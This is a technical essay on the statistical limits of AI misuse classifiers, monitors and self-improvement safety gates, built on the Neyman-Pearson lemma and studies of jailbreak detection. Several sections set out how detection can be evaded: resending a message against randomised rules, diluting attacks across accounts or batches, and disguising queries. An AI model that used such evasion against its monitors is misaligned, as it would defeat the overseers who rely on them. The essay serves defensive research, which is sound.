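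Small errors also add up, because the log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the estimated log ratio is off by 0.05 per token in a 400-token prompt. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to about 1, which changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7. If they all point the same way, they add up to 20, a factor of nearly 500 million. An error that slightly favours "unsafe" on every token would push long harmless prompts above short attacks. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, prove an upper bound on the error in the average log ratio that also grows in proportion to the number of tokens, though actual errors may be far smaller.

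The moderation loss corrects some of these errors because it penalises a wrong score whatever the cause. In the two-word example, it would train the model to give the word a lower probability under "safe", even though a true likelihood would not do this. When the developers padded prompts with harmless filler, LLaDA-Guard's F1 stayed close to its peak. Length bias may therefore be small in practice, but the lemma does not rule it out.

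Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, met the same difficulty when they used the Neyman-Pearson lemma to detect a classifier's mistakes. They proved one score optimal if the classifier's internal features are normally distributed, and another optimal in the limit of unlimited data. In practice they also add scores so that each can offset the other's weaknesses. Adding them couldn't help if either score already ranked items by the true likelihood ratio.

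### The ratio of which two classes?

Even a perfect estimate of the likelihood ratio would be the ratio for the training data, which differs from the ratio for deployed traffic. Safety datasets often contain many difficult benign examples. Suppose the harmful training messages have the same mix of the four earlier types as real harmful traffic, but the developers choose a different mix for the benign messages.

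| Type | Share of benign training messages | Ratio in training | Ratio in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyday requests | 50% | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| B, general questions about dangerous subjects | 15% | 2 | 3.75 |
| C, requests for detailed instructions | 25% | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| D, disguised requests | 10% | 4 | 80 |

A guard that learned the training ratios exactly would rank B above C. At a 2% budget in real traffic, it would flag all of D and some of B, catching 46% of the harm when the ceiling is 60%. Its ROC curve would also be non-concave, even though the guard is a perfect likelihood-ratio test for its training data.

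### Performance at a strict budget

*Safety Reconstructed* reports no ROC curve, AUC or TPR at a fixed FPR, so its results don't show which guard catches the most harmful content at an FPR of 1% or 0.1%, or whether LLaDA-Guard's curve is concave.

AUPRC can't fill this gap, because differences between small FPRs barely affect it when harmful messages are common in the test set. If two guards each catch half the harmful messages, one at an FPR of 0.1% and the other at 1%, their precision is 99.8% and 98.0% in a balanced test set, but 4.8% and 0.5% when 1 message in 10,000 is harmful.

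LLaDA-Guard might do well under strict limits on false positives. Verdict-token scores tend to cluster near zero and one, while LLaDA-Guard makes fewer errors at over 90% confidence than the other top guards. It also raised no false alarms on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard raised five each. But ShieldGemma also raised none, and zero false alarms in 339 prompts is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%.

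A guard can be well calibrated and still fall short of the ceiling. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) gives the standard definition: a log-likelihood-ratio score is calibrated if recomputing the log-likelihood ratio from the score alone gives the same value. For example, items that score 3 should be about 20 times as common among harmful items as among benign ones, since e³ is about 20. If this holds at every score, the ROC curve is concave, but it may still lie well below the ceiling.

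## Does the ceiling still apply when attackers adapt and traffic changes?

The Neyman-Pearson lemma holds for any pair of fixed distributions, so current traffic always has a ceiling. That ceiling moves when attackers change their methods or ordinary users change what they ask about, and a classifier fitted to last month's traffic may end up far below the new one. The ceiling is lower for an operator who wants a guarantee against every possible attack, but judging more evidence at once can raise it.

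### One threshold against several attack families

The lemma applies to tests between simple hypotheses, which specify one distribution each. A composite hypothesis allows a set of distributions. For example, "this message comes from today's mix of jailbreaks" is a simple hypothesis, but it becomes composite if the message could come from any jailbreak. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes one version of the composite problem in which every observation comes from the same unknown distribution, and another in which an adversary can pick a different distribution for each observation. Harmful traffic is closer to the adversarial version, because attackers notice which of their messages get through.

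A small example shows what this costs. Benign traffic is 90% type X, 5% type Y and 5% type Z. One attack family sends only type Y and another sends only type Z. Against either family alone, the ceiling reaches 100% at an FPR of 5%, since the operator can flag every message of that type. Catching both families completely takes an FPR of 10%. With a budget of 5%, the operator has these options:

| Rule | TPR, family that sends Y | TPR, family that sends Z |
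|---|---|---|
| Flag all of type Y | 100% | 0% |
| Flag all of type Z | 0% | 100% |
| Flag a random half of Y and of Z | 50% | 50% |

No rule can guarantee a detection rate above 50%. If a rule flags a share y of type Y and a share z of type Z, its FPR is at least 5% × (y + z). Within the 5% FPR budget, y + z can't exceed 1, so the smaller of the two can't exceed one half.

If 90% of today's attacks are of type Y, flagging everything of type Y catches 90% of them and is the best test for today's traffic. Once attackers notice that type Z always gets through, they will switch to it, and the test will no longer be the best.

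### The best guarantee

A minimax test has the best possible worst-case result over all the distributions that might apply. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) fixes a limit on the false positive rate and ranks tests by their guaranteed power, which for a safety classifier is the lowest TPR over all the attacks considered.

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, proved that for a broad class of sets of distributions, the minimax test is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between one benign distribution and one harmful distribution. These two are called the least-favourable pair because they are the hardest to tell apart of all the pairs with one distribution from each set.

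The example has only one benign distribution, and the least-favourable harmful distribution is half Y and half Z. Both types then have a likelihood ratio of 10, and the ceiling at a 5% budget is 50%. A mixture of 70% Y and 30% Z would be easier to catch, with a ceiling of 70%. Flagging only type Y also catches half of the least-favourable mixture, but to guarantee 50% against every mixture, the operator has to flag half of each type at random. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) note in their survey *Minimax Robust Detection* that minimax tests often perform about equally well under every distribution in the set, as the random rule does here.

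So the example has a minimax ceiling, a straight line from the origin to the point where the FPR is 10% and the TPR is 100%. To draw one for real misuse, someone would have to specify the set of possible attacks. Fauß and colleagues explain that such a set has to be large enough to contain the distributions that matter and small enough for its worst case to be meaningful. If the benign and harmful sets share a distribution, no test can separate them in the worst case. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) gives a way to check that a proposed test is minimax, but doesn't prove that one exists for every pair of sets.

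The ceiling gets low quickly if attackers have a free choice of messages. Let h be the share of benign traffic made up of messages that would also serve an attacker's purpose. If the attacker can send any mixture of these messages, then for budgets up to h

best guaranteed TPR = FPR budget / h

The least-favourable attacker sends the useful messages in the same proportions as benign users do. If h is the share of benign messages that would serve an attacker, each useful message then has a likelihood ratio of 1/h, and flagging them at random is as good as any other rule. In the example, h is 10% and the false-positive budget is 5%, so the highest TPR anyone can guarantee from single messages is 5%/10% = 50%. If h is 1% and the budget is 0.1%, it is 10%.

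Real attackers have less freedom than this. A message that looks ordinary may not produce the answer they want, and disguising a request can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this drop in quality by wrapping hard science questions in two jailbreaks that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, but only 32.3% with one of them and 49% with the other. The drop differed between the two jailbreaks, so attackers may find others that reduce accuracy even less.

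Minimax tests aren't always the right choice. Fauß and colleagues recommend estimating whatever is unknown and adapting to it, if that can be done reliably. An operator who can retrain within days of a new attack may prefer retraining to a minimax test that catches half as many of today's attacks.

### When the benign traffic changes

The benign side is composite too. Different products have different users, and the same users ask different things during exam season or an election.

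Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that use a model's internal signals on benign traffic that differed from the traffic used to set their thresholds. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to real users' benign prompts from ToxicChat. The detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded a 5% FPR.

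This also makes detection look better than it is. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, but it also flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat's benign prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was 5.4% and it caught an average of 57.0% of attacks. The small number of Dolly prompts doesn't explain the difference, because equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave lower false-positive rates. For MTK, the difference is partly because its benign reference prompts include some from Dolly, and Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts.

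The refusal rate can also be lower in production than expected. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's older classifiers refused a smaller share of production traffic than of WildChat. Users face fewer refusals in that case, but part of the intended budget goes unused.

Recalibrating on recent traffic fixes most of this, but traffic changes again before the next recalibration. Robust statistics has a standard way to allow for such changes. Fauß and colleagues recount that in 1965 Peter Huber found the minimax test for data in which a small fraction of observations could be anything. It is the usual likelihood-ratio test with the ratio clipped, so that no single observation counts as overwhelming evidence.

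Of the four message types from earlier, type D, the disguised requests, makes up 0.5% of benign messages and 40% of harmful ones, a harmful-to-benign ratio of 80. Suppose 1% of benign traffic may have changed in some unknown way. At worst, all of that 1% has become type D, for example because a popular new app sends encoded text. Type D would then make up about 1.5% of benign traffic, and its ratio would fall to about 27. To be sure of staying within a 1% false-positive budget, the operator can flag only about two-thirds of type D messages, which catches 26.8% of harmful messages. If the operator knew the benign distribution exactly, the best TPR at that budget would be 46.7%.

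### When covering one attack uncovers others

Updating a detector for a new attack can weaken it against old ones. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK, which misses most suffix attacks. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like those attacks, in three variants, and reset the threshold to a 5% budget each time.

| Model | TPR on suffix attacks, before and after | Average TPR on the other eleven families, before and after |
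|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, then 100% | 78.5%, then 72.7–76.2% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, then 100% | 56.3%, then 42.1–49.2% |
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, then 37.6–70.6% | 61.0%, then 56.4–58.6% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, then 0–33.9% | 47.2%, then 9.5–13.8% |

As a control, the researchers also replaced 200 references with ordinary malicious prompts. On Llama-3 this had almost no effect, so the suffix-like references caused both the gain and the loss. On Llama-2, the control lowered the average for the other families to 55.5%, so the loss there may come from replacing references, regardless of what replaces them.

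On Llama-3, the trade looks good if all twelve families are equally common, because the overall average rises from 72% to between 75% and 78%. On Mistral, every number got worse, though detection on that model is unstable anyway. Redrawing the reference prompts at random, with everything else fixed, produced TPRs on suffix attacks ranging from 0% to 100%.

The trade in the Llama-3 row comes from MTK's score and isn't forced by the text of the prompts, so the row is not a real-life version of types Y and Z. Running the perplexity baseline alongside MTK avoids the trade on three of the four models. The attackers in this study also never adapted. They sent published jailbreaks without any knowledge of the detector, so the TPRs are probably higher than they would be against someone trying to evade detection.

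### Why random rules fail against repeated attempts

As shown above, random decisions repair a non-concave ROC curve and give the 50% guarantee against types Y and Z. Both results apply to single messages, but an attacker can send more than one.

The coin toss between two of MTK's thresholds, for example, caught 71% of the suffix attacks on Llama-2. If an attacker makes k attempts and the system tosses the coin afresh each time, then

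Pr(at least one attempt passes) = 1 − 0.71^k

The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 82%, and the attacker needs between three and four attempts on average. Against the 50% rule, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 97%.

A fixed threshold gives the same message the same result every time, so an attacker whose message is blocked has to find a different one that scores lower. That takes some work, even if it is easy. If a coin toss decides, the attacker can resend the same message until it gets through.

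An operator could toss the coin once per account instead of once per message. Repeating a message from the same account would then be useless, but 29% of accounts would have no protection against these attacks, and an attacker with five accounts would again have an 82% chance that at least one of them is unprotected. Reviewing an account after its first flag helps more, because the attacker then stays undetected only by passing on the first attempt, which happens 29% of the time.

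Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula is only a guide. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks spread over several turns, cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that such attacks work much like repeated single attempts. The success rate after k attempts followed

S(k) = A − B × e^(−ck)

The coin toss is the special case in which A and B are both 1 and c is 0.34. If A were below 1, some requests would keep failing however often the attacker tried.

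### Judging the whole exchange

Attackers who adapt to a classifier exploit information that its inputs leave out. Giving the classifier more information changes the distributions of harmful and benign inputs it has to distinguish, and can raise the ceiling for both old and new attacks.

In some jailbreaks, the prompt sets up a code and the answer then calls chemical reagents "food flavorings". Suppose that 1% of benign prompts set up a code and 1% of benign answers discuss food flavorings, independently. A system that checks prompts and answers separately, and flags either sign, has an FPR of about 2%. A system that flags only the combination catches the same attacks with an FPR of 0.01%.

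Cunningham and colleagues compared an exchange classifier with the older pair of separate classifiers, setting both systems to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and paid people to look for jailbreaks. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
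|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier did better on both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't achieve. But two vulnerabilities is so few that, if the systems were equally robust and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to judge answers and cost about 50% more to run, so the extra context isn't the only possible reason for the improvement.

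### Adding internal activations

A probe can raise the ceiling for a system that has only a few imperfect scores, though not the ceiling for the full text. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, with every system set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Averaging a probe's score with that of a small external classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more than averaging two external classifiers, which takes more compute.

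The reason seems to be that the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. The benefit is easy to calculate if both scores follow bell curves with the same separation d and have correlation r within each class. The average of the two then has separation

d × √(2 / (1 + r))

With d = 3, one score alone catches 46% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. Adding a second score raises this to 50% if their correlation is 0.9 and to 65% if it is 0.5. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for testing, which slightly overstates how well the combinations perform. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

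### Adding up many messages

An operator can also detect more attacks by judging messages from the same sender together. With types Y and Z, no rule applied to single messages could guarantee a detection rate above 50% at an FPR budget of 5%. But if benign messages are independent, only 1% of benign pairs contain no type X. Flagging every pair without type X catches every attacker who sends only Y and Z, including one who switches between them, at an FPR of 1%.

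This fits a more general result from *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (2013), which studies an adversary who chooses each new distribution after seeing the earlier observations. The paper proves that when observations are plentiful, this adversary is no harder to detect than the worst fixed distribution in the permitted set. *Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination* (2023) states that the sets must be closed and convex for this to hold, so any mixture of two permitted distributions must also be permitted. The theorem describes how fast errors shrink as observations accumulate, so it doesn't help an operator who has to judge a single message.

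If messages are independent, the likelihood ratio of a group is the product of the individual messages' ratios, so their logarithms add. If each message's score is normally distributed, with means for benign and harmful senders one standard deviation apart, the means of the total score over n messages are √n standard deviations apart.

| Messages judged together | Separation | Best TPR at 0.1% FPR |
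|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.8% |
| 9 | 3 | 46.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 81.9% |

A score that is nearly useless on one message catches about 82% of attackers after sixteen messages. The FPR here is the share of benign groups that the system flags, not the share of individual benign messages.

The calculation assumes that every message from an attacker carries the signal. If only eight of the sixteen do, thresholding the total catches 13.8%. If only four do, it catches 1.8%, no more than thresholding a single message would.

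Independence between messages matters just as much. A toxicologist's questions all sound alarming, so sixteen of them provide less evidence of misuse than sixteen independent messages would. If scores from the same sender have a correlation of 0.2 in both classes, the TPR for sixteen messages falls from 82% to 14%. Even an unlimited number of messages would raise it only to about 20%.

A conversation may turn harmful halfway through, so it's also unclear when to start counting. *SafeDream* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks early, uses a running total known as CUSUM. After each turn, it adds the log-odds of harm, minus the average for benign conversations, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A long innocent opening therefore can't offset evidence of harm in later turns. But the amounts added average zero in a benign conversation, so chance alone pushes the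 total up over time, and very long innocent conversations may set off the alarm. Subtracting slightly more at each turn would reduce these false alarms but slow down detection.

### Testing whole batches of traffic

Some misuse is visible only across accounts. A two-sample test can look for it by checking whether a batch of recent traffic seems to come from the same distribution as a reference sample of benign traffic. The test needs no examples of attacks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies such a test to a model's internal activations and reports that it detects jailbreaks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

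*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) measured how much dilution such a test can tolerate. Model extraction means sending a model many queries to train a copy on its answers. Each query usually looks harmless on its own, so the problem differs from screening for harmful content, but the statistics are the same. The test compared windows of 1,500 queries with benign traffic and had an FPR of 0.3%.

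| Share of attack queries in the window | TPR |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 59.0% |

Detection depends heavily on window size. In a smaller set of tests where 5% of queries were attacks, the TPR was 74.4% for windows of 1,500 queries and 1.2% for windows of 100. In one test case, also with 5% attack queries, detection fell from 84% to 70% when the attacker chose queries that looked more like benign ones, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

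The reference sample has to be free of attack queries. When they made up 1% of it, detection at a 5% attack share roughly halved, to 31%. When they made up 5%, the test flagged 63% of purely benign windows. Operators who recalibrate on recent traffic run this risk, because that traffic may already include unnoticed attacks.

A monitor can reduce dilution by grouping related traffic first. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who split a hacking task among AI agents on many accounts. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks. The researchers' monitor clusters similar transcripts from different accounts and passes a cluster to a language model once the cluster contains enough moderately suspicious transcripts. It caught the attacks about 30% earlier than standard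 monitors, but its advantage shrank as benign traffic grew.

Ordinary users can look coordinated too. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested several detectors on real chat logs with simulated extraction campaigns added. In 24 weeks of traffic, a test like that of Liu and colleagues raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, though its thresholds were set for a 1% rate. Khilar's most robust detector flags accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. On 17 later weeks, it caught every campaign that drew its queries from a mathematics dataset, with false alarms at 1.9%. But it flagged a benign group just as reliably when the group ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts. The campaigns also made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. At shares of 2.5% or less, no detector controlled its false-alarm rate and still detected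 campaigns usefully.

Khilar also proves a limit of the same form as the one for single messages. If a benign group behaves exactly like the campaign in a share π of weeks, no test with a false-alarm rate of at most α can detect the campaign with a probability above α/π. If the group appears in one week out of ten and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the probability of detection is at most 10%.

If campaign weeks differ even slightly from benign ones, observing more weeks makes the campaign easier to detect. When weeks are independent and each campaign week provides an average log-likelihood ratio of D, the best sequential test with false-positive rate α needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average to detect the campaign. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is about nine weeks, by which time the attacker may have finished.

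## Does the ceiling prove that classifiers cannot keep a system safe over many decisions?

The ceiling applies to a single decision, and it becomes much tighter when a fixed amount of risk must cover many decisions. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, concludes that no classifier can keep a self-improving system safe indefinitely while letting it improve, and that developers should use verification instead. The many-decision limit is correct, but the conclusion about classifiers doesn't follow from it, because the proposed verifier is also a test and the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to it too.

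The argument concerns gates, which decide whether a system may adopt a proposed change to itself. "Positive" here means the gate accepts the change, so the TPR is the share of safe changes it accepts, and the FPR is the share of unsafe changes it accepts.

### Spreading one risk budget over many decisions

Scrivens requires the sum of the FPRs of a gate that runs forever to stay finite, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The sum of its TPRs must also grow without limit, or the system eventually stops improving.

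Suppose the FPRs of N decisions may add up to at most B. Because the ceiling is concave, the best plan is to give every decision the same share. For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, spending 2% on one decision and nothing on another gives TPRs that add up to 14.6%. Spending 1% on each gives 18.5%. The highest possible total is therefore

maximum total TPR = N × (height of the ceiling at an FPR of B/N)

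This holds for any pair of fixed distributions. The table applies it to the same two bell curves, with B = 1. The last column is for a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes, the rate Scrivens assumes, at no risk.

| Decisions | FPR per decision | Best TPR | Safe changes accepted, at most | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 | 5,000 |
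| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 | 500,000 |

The totals count every proposal as safe when adding up benefits and as unsafe when adding up risks. If half of one million proposals were safe, the best classifier would accept about 44 safe changes and still have a 39% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change.

If the likelihood ratio never exceeds some number M, the TPR is at most M times the FPR, so the total TPR is at most M × B, however many decisions there are. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind for gates that test each change on fresh data. The paper also shows that the result may mean little in practice. With up to 512 plus-or-minus measurements per change, its bound on the ratio is 2^512, so the gate must eventually stop accepting changes, but the bound is too large to usefully predict when.

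### Eighteen classifiers

Scrivens tested classifiers on a neural network controller with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Each proposed change added random noise to the parameters, and about 19% of these changes left a safe controller safe.

Three of the eighteen configurations were gates built for this task, which ran for 500 steps:

| Gate | Mean FPR | Mean TPR |
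|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 37% | 42% |
| Retrained every 50 steps | 2% | 1% |
| Adaptive safety boundary | 9% | 5% |

The retrained gate rejected everything after step 42. The other fifteen configurations were standard classifiers, from logistic regression to a deep network, trained on 1,000 examples. Their total FPRs ranged from 49 to 89 and their total TPRs from 64 to 112. Each classifier's total TPR was only 1.04 to 1.54 times its total FPR, so the classifiers could barely tell safe changes from unsafe ones. The deep network classified its training data perfectly but still had a total FPR of 52 and a total TPR of 66.

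These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they don't test the many-decision limit. Scrivens ran them at their natural thresholds instead of giving each decision a small share of a fixed budget. Any gate, even one with a TPR of 99.9%, will eventually exceed any finite budget if its FPR stays above some positive number.

### The verifier's own test

The verifier starts from a controller that is known to be safe on 100 fixed routes. The controller's margin, m, is the closest the robot comes to an obstacle on any of them. A Lipschitz constant, L, limits how far the robot's path can shift for a given change in the parameters, so a change shorter than m/L can't make the robot hit anything on those routes. The verifier accepts only changes shorter than m/L, so the accepted controllers form a ball around the safe one.

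In the main test, the radius of the ball was 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. It took about 0.01 milliseconds per change, compared with 410 milliseconds for simulating the robot.

However, the noise in this test was about 30 times smaller than in the classifiers' test. At the classifiers' noise level, a typical change is about 21 times as long as the radius, and the verifier accepted nothing. At the smaller noise level, all 500 changes were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. Scrivens says the results don't apply to systems with safety margins so large that they need no gate, and the system in this test looks like one of them.

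The value of L in that test was also an estimate, 44.57, which already included a safety factor of 2.5. Scrivens's provable bound for a 240-parameter controller is 112. If that bound applies here, the radius shrinks to about 0.003, and nearly all of the 500 changes would have been too long to accept.

The system can travel further than one radius by moving to an accepted controller, checking its safety again and drawing a new ball around it. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, this worked without error in four of five runs. In the fifth, the verifier accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks.

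Scrivens also tried the method while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The ball covered 158 of the 200 training steps. The other 42 required a safety check with ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. With a stricter check of 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and did not count as safe at the end of training. Scrivens says this experiment tests the mechanism, not whether the safety check is adequate.

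### Does the result separate two kinds of gate?

The verifier accepts or rejects each proposed change, so it is a test in the lemma's sense and a gate by Scrivens's own definition. The proof against classifiers must therefore rely on an assumption that the verifier doesn't satisfy.

That assumption is overlap, which means that any group of changes that sometimes occurs among safe changes must also sometimes occur among unsafe ones. If overlap held, a verifier with zero risk would have to reject everything. Overlap fails if the ball contains some safe changes and no unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio inside the ball is then infinite, and the ceiling starts at an FPR of 0 and a TPR equal to the share of safe changes that fall inside. If that share is one half, the formula that gave 87 safe changes in a million decisions gives 500,000.

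Scrivens excludes perfectly separable distributions, but this exclusion is too narrow, because a gate can accept safe changes at zero risk if even one region contains them and no unsafe changes. The problem is clearest in a test on synthetic data, where safe and unsafe items follow overlapping bell curves in 50 dimensions. With a separation of 2 and a total budget of 1, the ceiling is 95 acceptances over 500 decisions. Scrivens compares this with 500 for the ball verifier. But a bell curve is positive everywhere, so unsafe items can occur in every ball, and a zero-risk gate would accept none of the 500.

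The comparison therefore involves different evidence and different distributions of changes. Some classifiers received only 13 summary numbers about each controller, such as the average size of its parameters, which don't determine its distance from the safe controller. Others received all 240 parameters, from which the distance can be calculated, but their training didn't include the fact that every change within a certain distance was safe.

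Verification has an advantage over testing on samples. To show from samples that a gate's FPR is below one in a million, a developer would need to test about 3 million unsafe changes and have the gate reject all of them. A valid proof can show that the FPR is zero without any samples. The lemma doesn't capture this advantage because it assumes both distributions are known.

Scrivens responds to doubts about the verifier by arguing that the two kinds of gate fail for different reasons. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, the verifier's zero risk follows from provable bounds. For language models, it depends on whether the estimate of L is high enough, which engineers can investigate, whereas a classifier's risk is mathematically unavoidable under overlap. That is a fair distinction between a proof and an estimate, but it still assumes overlap for the classifier and not for the verifier.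 Scrivens also acknowledges that the verifier guarantees safety only on the chosen routes or prompts, that the permitted changes get smaller as the number of parameters grows, and that the work doesn't analyse adversarial changes.

### Two ways to keep accepting changes

A classifier can also escape the limit by collecting more evidence for each decision. Independent measurements add up in the same way as messages from one sender. If each measurement has a separation of 1, a classifier needs 23 per decision to accept half of all safe changes at an FPR of one in a million. Over a million decisions, that matches the verifier's 500,000 accepted changes. For a billion decisions, at an FPR of one in a billion, it needs 36 measurements per decision.

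A stricter gate needs more evidence, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the strictness. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient sample size for a gate that compares a changed system with the current one on fresh tasks. For a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the average score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 2,100 tasks are enough at a 5% risk of error, and about 5,500 at a risk of one in a million.

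If the evidence is capped, the gate soon rejects most small improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated the Neyman-Pearson limit for a gain of 0.1 and at most 512 measurements, with a total risk of 5% divided among all attempts in shrinking shares. The best possible test would accept the improvement 62% of the time on the first attempt, 15% on the tenth and 4% on the fortieth. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also find that the limit depends on the evidence. Their first rule for approving changes to an AI agent's prompts and tools has a performance ceiling, which another rule can exceed by also measuring how much each change harms tasks the agent could already do.

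The other way to avoid the ceiling is to limit the share of accepted changes that are bad instead of their total number. Each good change then allows more risk later. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested such a gate on agents that rewrite their own prompts and workflows. Over 30 rounds in each of six settings, an average of 2.8% of its accepted changes were not improvements, compared with 45.6% for a gate that accepted any change with a higher score. Of two gates with a strict limit on the total, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes across all runs.

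The idea is older than self-improving agents. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical software and found that limiting the number or proportion of bad approvals controlled gradual deterioration without blocking many useful updates. Limiting the proportion suits changes that developers can undo, but it is a poor safeguard if a single bad change could be catastrophic, because it allows more bad changes in total as the system keeps improving.

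### What carries over to misuse screening

For misuse classifiers, a positive is again a flagged message, and missing an attack corresponds to accepting an unsafe change. Suppose benign and harmful scores follow bell curves three standard deviations apart. To miss on average only one of 1,000 attacks, the operator would have to flag 54% of benign messages. If the operator may instead wrongly flag only 100 of a million benign messages, the best possible test catches 24% of attacks.

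These losses arise whenever the distributions overlap and the evidence per message is fixed, but Scrivens's figures don't apply to misuse because they assume fixed distributions, and attackers adapt. The figures also depend on the separation between the distributions, which nobody has measured for harmful messages in general. It was between 0.06 and 0.09 in Scrivens's simulated robots, but those values can't be used to estimate it for prompts.

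The bell-curve shape matters just as much. If 1% of attacks looked like nothing in benign traffic, a classifier could catch all of those, or 10,000 in a million attacks, without a single false alarm. With bell curves one standard deviation apart, it could catch at most 87 in a million on a total budget of 1 false alarm. At such low FPRs, it is hardly possible to tell from test data which assumption is closer to the truth.

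The verifier also has no obvious counterpart for text. A small change to a controller's parameters shifts the robot's path only slightly, but a small change to a prompt can reverse its purpose. For example, a question about how to stop two chemicals from reacting may differ by only a few words from one about how to make them react, so a new prompt isn't necessarily harmless because it is close to a known harmless one.
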